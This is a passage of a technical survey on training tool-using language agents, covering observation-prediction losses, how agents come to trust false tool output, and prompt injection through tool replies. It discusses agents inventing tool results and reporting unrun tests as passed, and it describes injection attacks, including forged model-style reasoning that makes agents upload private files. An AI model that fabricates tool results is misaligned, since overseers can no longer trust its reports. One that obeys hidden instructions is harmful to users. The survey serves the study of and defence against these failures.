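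Zhang and colleagues also tested ECHO itself, starting from their action-only SFT models. With the larger model, it lowered pass@1 from GRPO's 12.3 to 9.6 and raised pass@16 from 23.6 to 25.8. With the smaller model, it raised pass@1 from 5.6 to 5.9. In both papers, when the model had already learned from demonstrations, ECHO barely changed or lowered the success rate of single attempts on TerminalBench-2.0.

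### Choosing which text to predict

ECHO and ActObs train on nearly everything the terminal returns, and much of it is hardly worth predicting. A page of shopping results, for instance, contains random product codes, and cross-entropy gives such improbable tokens the largest gradients.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes PaW, a method that selects and weights its prediction targets. It keeps the 75 percent of turns in which the agent's action was least predictable, measured by the average −log probability of the action's tokens. The reasoning is that the result of a routine action teaches the model little.

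Within these turns, PaW replaces the loss −log p with 1 − p, which changes the gradient on the correct token's logit from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.001, the gradient falls from 0.999 to 0.001, so a random product code has almost no effect on training. PaW also ignores any token whose probability is above 0.2.

The prediction loss gets less weight as the agent does better. For each group of attempts, the weight is 1 minus the ratio of the mean reward to the maximum reward. The weight is 1 if every attempt fails, 0.5 if half succeed, and 0 if all succeed.

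The price of the new loss is that its lowest point is no longer at the true probability. For the two-page tool, the average of 1 − p is

0.5 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · p = 0.5

whatever the model predicts. If page A appeared 60 percent of the time, the loss would be 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model would become certain of the more common page. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents this, because all updates stop while both pages have a probability above 0.2. A model trained this way can learn that both pages are possible, but it has no reason to learn how likely each one is.

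For choosing actions, this may be enough. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and averaged success rates over three training runs:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with shuffled pairs | 72.2 | 61.2 |
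| PaW with random tokens as targets | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Here the pairs stayed shuffled throughout reinforcement learning, and most of the gain disappeared. This is better evidence than the ActObs control that the benefit comes from learning what actions do.

With cross-entropy, the agent did worse than with GRPO alone. This doesn't contradict the ECHO results, because PaW's weight can be as high as 1, which is 20 times ECHO's, and ECHO also failed at high weights.

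The gains were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 3.0 points on ALFWorld, 4.0 on WebShop, and only about 1 point on question answering with a search engine. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rarely earned any reward when trained with GRPO alone. It succeeded on 4.0 percent of WebShop tasks after GRPO and 62.2 percent with PaW. Lu and colleagues think that prediction taught the model enough about the site to reach its first successes, which GRPO could then learn from.

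Models also had to pick the real result of an action from eight options, in 256 unfamiliar ALFWorld situations. The untrained model was right 28 percent of the time, the GRPO model 22 percent and the PaW model 42 percent. Learning which actions earn reward hadn't taught the GRPO model what those actions do, and may have made it slightly worse at predicting their results.

PaW keeps or drops whole turns. *Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects parts of each tool's reply, with a method called DGS-WM. The method splits the reply into sentences, or into blocks if the reply is a web page. It scores each piece by how probable the agent's actual next response would have been if the tool had returned only that piece, and keeps the pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the mean.

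Suppose a search in the Utzon example returns four sentences, and the agent then answers 2003. The average log-probabilities of this response after each sentence alone are −2.0, −1.9, −2.1 and −0.4. Their mean is −1.6 and their standard deviation is 0.70, so the threshold is −1.25. The agent still reads all four sentences, but only the last, which gives the year of the prize, becomes a training target.

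DGS-WM then multiplies the cross-entropy on the selected text by 1 − q, where q is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to that text's tokens. Text with q = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8, and text with q = 0.9, which the model already predicts well, has a weight of 0.1. An overall factor of 0.02 keeps the loss small.

Ran and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with their own runs of ECHO at the same overall weight. The question-answering figures are average exact-match scores, where single-hop questions need one fact and multi-hop questions need several:

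| Model | Test | GRPO | ECHO | DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Single-hop questions | 44.64 | 44.32 | 45.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Multi-hop questions | 18.88 | 17.71 | 22.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop success | 37.80 | 40.40 | 43.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single-hop questions | 45.93 | 48.75 | 50.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multi-hop questions | 35.79 | 38.15 | 40.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop success | 43.80 | 45.00 | 47.20 |

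DGS-WM scored highest on every test. ECHO improved the larger model's scores on every test but slightly lowered the smaller model's scores on question answering, possibly because a small model has less capacity to spare for irrelevant text. Removing the selection step lowered DGS-WM's multi-hop score with Qwen3-1.7B from 22.06 to 20.31, and removing the confidence weighting instead lowered it to 21.66. Some of these differences are small, and the tables have no error bars.

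DGS-WM selects text by how well it fits the agent's next response, which may be wrong. If the agent had answered 1957, DGS-WM would probably have kept the sentence about the design competition. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures a correlation and doesn't show that a sentence caused the response. The model also learns to predict only one or two sentences after a query, while a real search engine returns whole passages.

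*EnvRL* (2026) trains the agent to predict what its tools return and to infer which action caused a change, and it reduces the weights of both tasks during training.

### Could this teach agents to invent tool results?

All these methods make the model better at imitating tool output, which is the skill an agent would need to fake it. An agent with this skill could write a test command and then a convincing report that every test had passed, although no test had run. *Agent models* taught this skill on purpose, so that the model could practise without a real search engine.

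The harness supplies the real tool results, so the model's own predictions never enter the transcript. ECHO's loss also covers only the terminal output, so it doesn't directly train the agent to start writing a tool reply in its own turn.

This reply depends on a reliable harness, but in the runs Gurram studied, the harness let models answer before their tools could run. A harness also can't prevent an agent from making claims about tools in its own words. An agent that expects a test to pass might report that it passed without running it. If the code is correct, a reward based on the final result won't penalise the false report. Better predictions would make such guesses right more often, so training might discourage them less.

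Sethi and colleagues found that an agent may state a value even when the tool's reply is useless, so inserting the real reply doesn't help much in that case. A model trained to predict tool output might state a more plausible one.

Prediction training could also reduce invention. Real terminal output includes errors and failed tests, so a model trained on it with cross-entropy should learn how often commands fail. An agent that gives a test only a 60 percent chance of passing has a better reason to run it than one that is sure it will pass. This argument is weaker for PaW, whose loss doesn't teach accurate probabilities. It is also weaker for DGS-WM, whose targets are short passages that support the agent's next response, much like the text an agent would invent to justify an answer.

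None of the four papers measured how often the trained agents invented tool results, so these arguments are inferences from the training objectives. The papers report success rates and, in some cases, how well the models predict real output.

The success rates provide some indirect evidence. In the ECHO experiments, unit tests checked the agent's work at the end, so an invented result that misled the agent would often have made it fail the task. Scores mostly rose, so a large increase in such inventions is unlikely. But even the best ECHO model failed almost nine of ten attempts on TerminalBench-2.0, and inventions in those attempts would hardly affect the score. ECHO also reduced the average number of turns for Qwen3-8B on this benchmark from 24.3 to 19.8. The agent may have chosen better commands, or it may have skipped checks and relied on its own predictions of the results. Success rates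 are even less informative for question answering, where an attempt with an invented search result can still receive the full score.

A direct test would need no new training method. Researchers could take a GRPO model and an ECHO model trained from the same checkpoint and run both in a harness that lets them write past the end of a tool call. They could then give both models tools that return blank or redacted replies and count the claims that no tool output supports.

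## How reward teaches an agent to trust its tools

An agent that faithfully reports its tools' output can still give a wrong answer, because the tools can be wrong. A search engine may return an outdated page, and a sub-agent may misread a document. Reinforcement learning affects how readily the agent accepts such output, even when the loss excludes every token of it.

*Trust* here means how often the agent uses what a tool returned, and how that changes with the tool's reliability. The usual measure is the *adoption rate*, which is how often a false value ends up in the agent's answer after researchers swap it for the correct one in a tool's reply. A high rate doesn't prove that the agent is too trusting, since an agent that doesn't know the answer has little else to rely on. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports an *override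 rate*, which is the adoption rate on questions the model usually gets right without the tool.

An agent can adopt a value without believing it, for example by reporting a search result after noting in its reasoning that the result looks wrong. Adopting a value also differs from obeying an instruction hidden in tool output, since a false year for Utzon's prize contains no instruction.

### The reward for accepting everything

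Suppose an agent answers 40 percent of questions correctly from memory, and during training its search tool returns the right answer 99 percent of the time. The agent can give either the tool's answer or its own. The agent's errors are independent of the tool's, and the agent cannot tell from the tool's reply whether it is false.

An agent that adopts every tool reply as its answer earns an average reward of 0.99. Checking the replies can add at most 0.01, and only if the agent finds the right answer every time the tool is wrong. If it can only answer from memory, it will be right in 40 percent of those cases, which limits the gain to 0.004.

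The loss mask doesn't prevent this reward from shaping the agent's behaviour, because the agent's answer is still a training target. After a true reply, adopting earns 1 and answering from memory earns 0.4 on average, a difference of +0.6. After a false reply the difference is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average advantage of adopting over answering from memory is

0.99 · (+0.6) + 0.01 · (−0.4) = 0.594 − 0.004 = 0.59

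Training pushes the agent toward adopting a tool's reply about 150 times as strongly as it pushes the agent away from it, so the agent adopts more replies until it accepts nearly all of them.

If a developer then connects the agent to a tool that is right only 30 percent of the time, the same habit yields 30 percent correct answers. Without the tool, the agent would have answered 40 percent correctly.

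In practice some false replies look suspicious. Let the agent reject a share d of false replies and a share f of true ones, and answer from memory after each rejection. With r for the tool's reliability and m for the accuracy of the agent's memory, the change in average reward compared with adopting everything is

(1 − r) · d · m − r · f · (1 − m)

The first term is the gain from rejecting false replies, and the second is the loss from rejecting true ones. The table applies this to a fairly good check, which catches half of the false replies and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the true ones:

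| Tool's reliability | Reward for adopting everything | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.436 |

Training with a tool that is right 99 percent of the time discourages this check, although the check would help a great deal with a tool that is right 30 percent of the time. Even a check that caught every false reply would increase reward in training only if it rejected fewer than about 1 in 150 true replies.

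The most important assumption is that the agent's habit of trusting its tools carries over unchanged to a new tool. An agent might instead notice that the new tool's outputs contradict each other, or learn to trust a Python interpreter more than a web page. The reward also measures agreement with a reference answer, not truth. If the reference answers come from the same documents the search tool returns, the agent earns reward for repeating errors in those documents.

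Many training tools are also far less than 99 percent reliable. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of search agents based on about 100 training runs, found that the choice of document collection affected results more than the algorithm did. When the collection lacked the documents needed to answer a question, the model could earn reward by guessing from memory. The paper treats such rewards as noise, but by the calculation above they should also make the agent rely less on searching. However, training with missing passages does little to teach the agent to recognise false ones.

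### How often agents adopt false replies

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools, changing only the part of each reply that contained the answer.

The web search task used 418 factual questions, some with answers that change over time. Another model rewrote the real search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. In the main condition, the false answer was a plausible mistake, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The sub-agent summarised documents the agent couldn't read itself, and a false claim replaced a headline claim in each summary. The code executor ran a single arithmetic operation for each problem. The harness changed the printed number by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

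The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rates show that false replies often displaced answers the models already had. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading corrupted search results. On a subset of the questions, four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the plausible false search results, and their override rates were between 33 and 40 percent.

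The agents were still selective about which results they adopted. When the false search result was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell from 68.0 to 12.6 percent. With the code executor, adoption was 56.3 percent when the false result had the right sign and 14.7 percent when the sign was reversed. The agents also adopted search results more often for facts that change quickly (76.6 percent) than for facts that never change (59.7 percent), which makes sense because a model's memory of quickly changing facts is more likely to be out of date.

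Some of this trust is reasonable. A real Python interpreter almost never prints the wrong number, so an agent that prefers the interpreter's output to its own arithmetic will nearly always be right. The trust is harder to defend in results where the agent had a reason to doubt the tool.

In one experiment, six models received a reliability score with each search result and were instructed to consider it. They adopted 71.5 percent of false answers labelled 0.10 and 73.7 percent of those labelled 0.95. The models averaged about 53 percent correct without searching, so if the scores were accurate, they would have done much better to ignore sources labelled 0.10. The words "Low" and "High" had a slightly larger effect, with adoption rates of 70.3 and 74.9 percent.

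The models' reasoning also contained doubts that didn't affect their answers. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a false number from the code executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of cases, respectively, and included the correct number in 73 and 64 percent. But across the search and code tasks, only 4.2 percent of answers that adopted a false value included a warning to the user.

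Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models, taken just after the code executor's first output. It almost perfectly distinguished false outputs that the models went on to adopt from correct outputs. The activations therefore contained information that separates the two, at least for these artificial errors, but the models may not have been able to use it to find the right answer.

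One comparison suggests that agents treat tools differently from other sources. Six models adopted 40.2 percent of false numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8 percent when the same numbers came from the user. The tool condition's prompt also included an instruction to solve the problem with the tool, so part of this gap may come from the models following that instruction. For search results, it made little difference whether the source was a tool or the user.

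More distrust can reduce accuracy. Telling models to compare each search result with prior knowledge lowered average adoption from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but it also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent, probably because it often stopped searching. Telling models to run a different search whenever a result conflicted with prior knowledge lowered adoption less, to 70.0 percent, but did not lower accuracy.

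This evidence does not establish that reward caused the trust, because the 14 models went through different and mostly undisclosed training. Reasoning models usually go through more reinforcement learning, yet the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models adopted fewer false search results than the ordinary versions (63.1 versus 81.9 percent for the smaller model and 57.7 versus 75.7 percent for the larger). This counts against reward as the cause, although the extra reasoning before each answer may explain the difference by itself.

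### When a tool is worse than no tool

In the calculation, an agent with a bad tool did worse than an agent with no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice. It kept the prompt, the available actions and the step limit fixed and varied only the tool's replies, which gave faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence.

In the main misleading condition, the agent received paragraphs from the wrong pages every time it searched. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, FEVER, which asks whether a claim is supported, and a set of school mathematics problems with a calculator. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the others are accuracy:

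| Task and model | Faithful | No evidence | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading tool replies were worse than no replies in every case. The models are old, but on HotpotQA, performance dropped much more for GPT-4o than for the weaker Qwen2.5-7B.

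These scores don't directly measure how often the agent adopted false claims. FEVER has only a few possible verdicts, so an accuracy of 11 percent is well below guessing. Many attempts probably ended with no verdict or with a statement that the evidence was insufficient. If so, the agent kept relying on the search tool without adopting any particular false claim. In a more realistic test on HotpotQA, where the search returned wrong pages on the right topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it reached with no evidence.

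The score recovered to 39.1 when only an early reply was misleading and later searches could return good evidence. The 30 percent tool in the calculation is therefore most dangerous if it repeats the same error in every search, since a second search can expose errors that vary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a reply only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading replies but improved scores only modestly. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made results worse. This fits the formula for checking, in which the gain from each correct rejection is limited by m, the quality of the answer the agent can still give after rejecting a reply.

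A tool can also be mediocre rather than misleading. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by the links between them. The agents had to assign each scientific paper to one of 40 subjects, using its text and the network's prediction.

Qwen2.5 models agreed with the network's prediction 60 percent of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97 percent with 3 billion and 98 percent with 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more to the tool. But agreement barely rose between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo-2, agreed with the tool only 53 and 60 percent of the time.

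Deferring to the network was also a reasonable policy. Averaged over three groups of papers, the network was right 48 percent of the time, while the largest Qwen model without tools was right only 26 percent of the time. In a separate comparison, Mistral and OLMo-2 departed from the network's answers more often and scored 32 and 36 percent, whereas copying those answers would have scored 49 percent.

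Wang and Vemuri measure how much agents lose by deferring to the network tool by comparing them with an ideal chooser, which always picks the best of several methods and would have reached 66 percent. One of those methods looked up the subjects of linked papers. It beat the network, 81 to 71 percent, on papers linked mostly to others on the same subject. But the agents with the network tool didn't have the lookup, so it would be unfair to fault them for not using it.

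The agent's failure to ask for a warning is better evidence that it trusted the tool uncritically. The tool could also return an anomaly score, which the prompt described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. The agent was allowed six calls per paper, but in 83 percent of cases the 7-billion-parameter model made one call and adopted the label. It is less clear that more checking would have helped. A rule that chose between the network and the lookup based on how much the neighbours agreed barely changed overall accuracy, which was 47.5 percent instead of 48.1.

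This study shows that agents can defer almost completely to a tool that is wrong half the time, but it doesn't show how they came to do so. The prompt included an instruction to consult the tools before answering. The models also differed in size, and the study didn't compare any of them before and after reinforcement learning.

### Training with tools that fail

If reliable tools teach an agent to accept everything, training with less reliable ones might teach it to check. In the earlier table, the same check lowered reward when the tool was right 99 percent of the time and raised it when the tool was right 90 percent of the time. The kind of failure should also affect what the agent learns. An error message contains no answer to adopt, so the agent only has to learn to retry or look elsewhere. A plausible false answer looks like a success, and the agent can detect it only by comparing it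 with something else. Sethi and colleagues saw a similar difference with broken tools, as dishonest answers disappeared when the tool's reply had an error status.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of visible tool errors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips with tools for finding flights, hotels and restaurants. During training, each call had up to a 10 percent chance of failing and returning a message that the tool was not available. They then tested the agents with tools that always worked.

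Success rates were stable when up to 5 percent of tool calls failed and clearly lower at 10 percent. The successful example trajectories for this task averaged about nine tool calls. At that length, a 5 percent failure rate would cause at least one failed call in 37 percent of attempts, and a 10 percent rate would do so in 61 percent, so even the lower rate was a substantial disturbance.

This experiment shows that too many errors can make training less effective. It doesn't show whether the agents became more cautious, because the tests contained no errors or false answers. The task also favours trust. A plan fails if it includes any hotel or restaurant that isn't in the database, and the evaluation prompt requires "Absolute Trust in Tool Output".

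In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on simulated customer service for a shop, with both visible and silent tool failures. In the standard setting, each call had a 60 percent chance of a clean reply. The other calls could fail in nine ways, up to a limit on failures per attempt. Six of these ways were visible, such as timeouts and login errors, and three were silent (missing data, outdated values and factual errors). In some training tasks the agent could recover by retrying, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest no tool could complete the task.

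The untrained model rarely recovered from tool failures by itself, so the researchers added recovery advice to the prompt during training. The advice listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and checking, and estimates of how often each kind of failure could be overcome. Without the advice, the untrained model succeeded on 20.1 percent of 402 held-out tasks with failures, and the trained model on 26.4 percent. When the tools worked, success hardly changed, at 64.3 percent before training and 64.5 percent after. With the advice, the untrained model succeeded on 36.9 percent of the tasks with failures, and the trained model on 40.8 percent.

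The results for individual failures differ sharply between visible and silent ones. These are success rates in percent:

| Failure | Untrained | With advice | With advice and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Login error | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Outdated value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Factual error | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Advice helped greatly with timeouts and server errors, where the agent could see that something had gone wrong. With factual errors, advice made performance slightly worse, but training then added 10.5 points. This is some evidence that agents can learn from the final reward how to cope with false replies.

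But a higher success rate doesn't show that the agents adopted fewer false values. They may have repeated more calls for other reasons, or become better at the rest of the task. One attempt could also contain several kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues don't break down the failures by type for the trained model without advice, and they trained each model only once.

### Rewarding agents for resisting false answers

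The most direct test comes from the study by Yang and colleagues, who used GRPO to train three models on search results that were false about half the time. They took 452 questions and paired each with a correct and a corrupted set of results. The model wrote its answer after reading these results and received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct. The table gives the adoption rate for plausible false answers on new questions:

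| Model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | 95 percent interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1 | 80.6 | −6.0 to +1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8 | 71.3 | −1.6 to +6.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2 | 68.1 | −0.9 to +2.6 |

All three intervals include zero, so there is no clear effect in either direction. Several features of the experiment made a large drop unlikely, although the calculation might seem to predict one because adopting a false answer earned nothing in half of the training cases.

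Only a quarter of the corrupted sets consisted of plausible false answers, the kind used in the test. Half contained unrelated or invented values, which the models could learn to reject without becoming more careful about plausible ones. In the last quarter, four of the five results were correct.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose a model adopts 83 percent of false answers from search and otherwise answers from memory, with 40 percent accuracy. After a false search result, it would answer correctly about 7 percent of the time (0.17 × 0.4). With the four attempts per question used in the experiment, every attempt would fail in about three quarters of such groups. The more an agent already trusts its tools, the less often it rejects a false result and answers correctly, so training has fewer chances to reinforce that behavior.

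The search results were also fixed, so the models could not practise a second search and could only learn to prefer their memory. The training was short, at 226 updates.

Other methods did little better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, here one that resisted a false answer and one that adopted it. DPO lowered adoption by 4.8 points for Qwen3-30B and by 1.4 and 1.1 points for the other two models, but only the first change was clearly different from zero. SFT on successful examples had inconsistent effects. Even when 64 of the 258 examples showed an agent resisting a false result, adoption by GPT-OSS-20B rose by 9.7 points, possibly because the examples came from Qwen3-30B and were a poor fit for a different model.

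### What the loss mask has to do with trust

None of these experiments varied the loss mask on tool output, and the papers on ECHO and the other observation-prediction methods reported no adoption rates. The link between the mask and trust is therefore inferred from the training objective. Removing the mask would also train the model to predict the tool replies that appear in successful attempts, but it is unknown whether this would make the agent more trusting.

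An observation-prediction loss could plausibly make an agent either better or worse at catching false tool output. A model that predicts tool output well might notice a strange reply, such as a test that passes before the agent has fixed the bug. This would help less with a plausible error, because a passage that wrongly gives 1993 as the year of Utzon's prize is hardly stranger than one that correctly gives 2003. If the tools sometimes return false answers during training, the model would also learn to expect them and might even remember them as facts.

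Predicting mostly true replies could instead improve the agent's memory and so make checking more worthwhile. If the tool is right 99 percent of the time and the agent's memory is right 40 percent of the time, a check must be about 150 times as likely to reject a false reply as a true one to increase the agent's reward. If the memory were right 80 percent of the time, about 25 times as likely would be enough.

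## Instructions hidden in tool output

If a tool returns the wrong year for Utzon's prize, the agent may answer incorrectly, but a prompt injection can do more harm. An agent that can also send email might retrieve a page containing an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger.

The loss mask doesn't prevent an agent from following instructions hidden in tool output. With the mask, training doesn't teach the agent to write the text its tools return, but the agent can still act on that text.

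### The argument from the mask

The premise is correct, but writing an instruction and obeying one are different predictions. The mask removes

log π(hidden instruction | question, query)

from the loss. Whether the agent obeys depends on

π(next action | question, query, hidden instruction)

and the tokens of that next action are still training targets.

Let q be the probability that the agent obeys after reading the instruction, and let R_obey and R_ignore be the average rewards that follow. On average, the policy gradient changes the log-odds of obeying in proportion to

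q · (1 − q) · (R_obey − R_ignore)

The mask on tool text doesn't appear in this expression, so the effect depends on the reward and the training data. If no tool reply in training contains a hidden instruction, the agent never has to choose whether to obey one, and training affects that choice only through habits that carry over from other situations. If hidden instructions do occur but the reward depends only on the user's task, the difference in reward between obeying and ignoring them is zero as long as the agent still completes that task. Tool text can also give useful directions, such as an error message that names the next command to run. Following these earns reward, which might make the agent more willing to follow directions from tools in general.

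Verma recommends the mask to keep agents from inventing tool results, which is also a separate matter from obedience.

Masking failed in a similar way in an experiment on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) corrupted about a tenth of the training tokens and masked the loss at exactly those positions. The mask undid none of the damage, probably because the model still read the corrupted tokens when it predicted later ones. Keeping the loss but adding a flag to each corrupted token's input, which later predictions could use, undid about 40 percent of the damage. Corrupted tokens aren't hidden instructions, so this is only an analogy.

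The mask is not part of the model's input, so the model can infer who wrote each part of its context only from the wording and from the *role tags*, the markers that the harness puts around text from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself.

### How a model identifies the speaker

Developers train models to give these sources different authority. A user's request is an instruction, while a web page is information for carrying it out. This only works if the model keeps track of which text came from which source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether it does by measuring the model's internal activity.

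In ordinary conversations, text tagged as the user's also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn to recognise the wording instead of the tag. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues wrapped each passage of neutral web text in five different tags in turn: system, user, private reasoning, answer and tool output. They trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations at each token. Because the words were the same under all five tags, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags.

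In a short conversation about gardening with the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the figure was 83 percent. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, it was 85 percent again, and the probability of "user" was only 2 percent.

The same thing happened when Ye and colleagues put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The probes still assigned "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and never gave "tool" more than 20 percent.

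The results suggest that tags and wording affect the same internal signal, and that wording affects it more. In an invented example that starts from even odds, a tool tag lowers the log-odds of "user" by 1 and the phrasing of a request raises them by 3, so the probability of "user" is 88 percent. Training may produce this imbalance because tags and wording normally agree, so a model that relies mostly on wording rarely makes a mistake.

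Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion makes attacks work. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a private file. A standard injection succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts for most models and in 26 percent for the weakest. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to 56 to 70 percent for every model.

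Imitating the model's style mattered more than the argument. In tests with harmful requests in a chat, forged reasoning succeeded about as often with an absurd justification (60 percent) as with a plausible one (63 percent). Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style lowered success from 61 to 10 percent. The probes' average "reasoning" score also fell, from 79 percent for the original forgeries to 29 percent for the rewritten ones.

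For ordinary injections, the researchers kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it, for example by claiming it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the probe gave "user" the lowest probability and 70 percent in the group with the highest. The relationship remained after they controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed. This is still a correlation, since phrasing that makes a command look like the user's could also make it more persuasive in other ways. A stronger test would change the internal signal directly without changing the text.

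Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by identifying where the text came from. If so, a defence can score well on known attacks but fail when an attacker changes the wording.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also show how much wording matters in *ToolHazard*. They built simulated services, such as hospital records and hotel bookings, and hid instructions in the data that the agent would read. They presented the hidden tasks in six ways. Depending on the presentation, GPT-5 carried out between 1.2 and 59.1 percent of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 3.5 and 63.2 percent. Attacks also worked better when the agent encountered them early in a task, when they came near the end of a tool's reply, and when the reply was free text instead of a structured format such as JSON. All of these differences occurred despite the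 tool label.

### A reward for ignoring the hidden task

Since the choice to obey consists of action tokens, a reward can teach the agent to resist. The reward has to depend on whether the agent obeyed, so the training code must check for this. Mou and colleagues use

reward = success at the user's task − success at the hidden task

Programs inspect the final state of the simulated service and compute each score as the share of conditions met. Partial scores are therefore possible, but four simple outcomes show how the reward works:

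| What the agent completes | Reward for the user's task alone | ToolHazard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's task | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasks | 1 | 0 |
| Neither task | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hidden task | 0 | −1 |

A reward based only on the user's task is the same whether or not the agent also leaks a file. When the agent completes the task, the ToolHazard reward is 0 if it also obeyed hidden instructions and 1 if it didn't. Suppose an agent always completes the user's task and obeys hidden instructions 40 percent of the time. By the earlier formula, the push on its log-odds of obeying is 0.4 · 0.6 · (1 − 1) = 0 with the ordinary reward and 0.4 · 0.6 · (0 − 1) = −0.24 with the ToolHazard reward.

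But an agent that finishes both tasks scores the same as one that does nothing, even though only the first does useful work for the user and causes a security breach. A developer who thinks the breach outweighs the useful work could double the penalty, lowering the score for finishing both tasks to −1.

Mou and colleagues argue that their reward doesn't encourage the agent to do nothing, because the highest score requires finishing the user's task. This is true of the best possible policy, but GRPO compares only the attempts it has sampled. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and −1, their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so an attempt that did nothing and scored 0 isn't reinforced. If no attempt finishes the task cleanly and the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the same attempt is reinforced with an advantage of +1.

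To avoid this, the agent needs to succeed fairly often before adversarial training begins. Mou and colleagues first trained their models with SFT on successful attempts in environments without attacks, then used GRPO on 329 tasks with attacks. The table gives results in percent for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. AgentDojo is a separate benchmark with tasks such as banking and email. The "ordinary training" rows appear to be SFT followed by reinforcement learning without attacks.

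| Model and training | ToolHazard tasks | ToolHazard attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 38.2 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 14.2 |
| 4B, ordinary training | 68.9 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 13.1 |
| 4B, with attacks | 70.7 | 22.8 | 41.7 | 7.2 |
| 8B, before training | 67.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 29.2 |
| 8B, ordinary training | 73.9 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 27.1 |
| 8B, with attacks | 75.9 | 18.1 | 52.1 | 18.3 |

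Training with attacks gave the lowest attack success in every column, and the models also improved at ordinary tasks, so there is no sign here that they learned to do nothing.

On the ToolHazard tests, ordinary training alone raised attack success for the smaller model and almost halved it for the larger one. The smaller model may have become more vulnerable because it became more capable, since an agent that can barely use its tools can't carry out a hidden task either. If these runs used the standard mask, they are further evidence that masking doesn't determine how vulnerable a model becomes.

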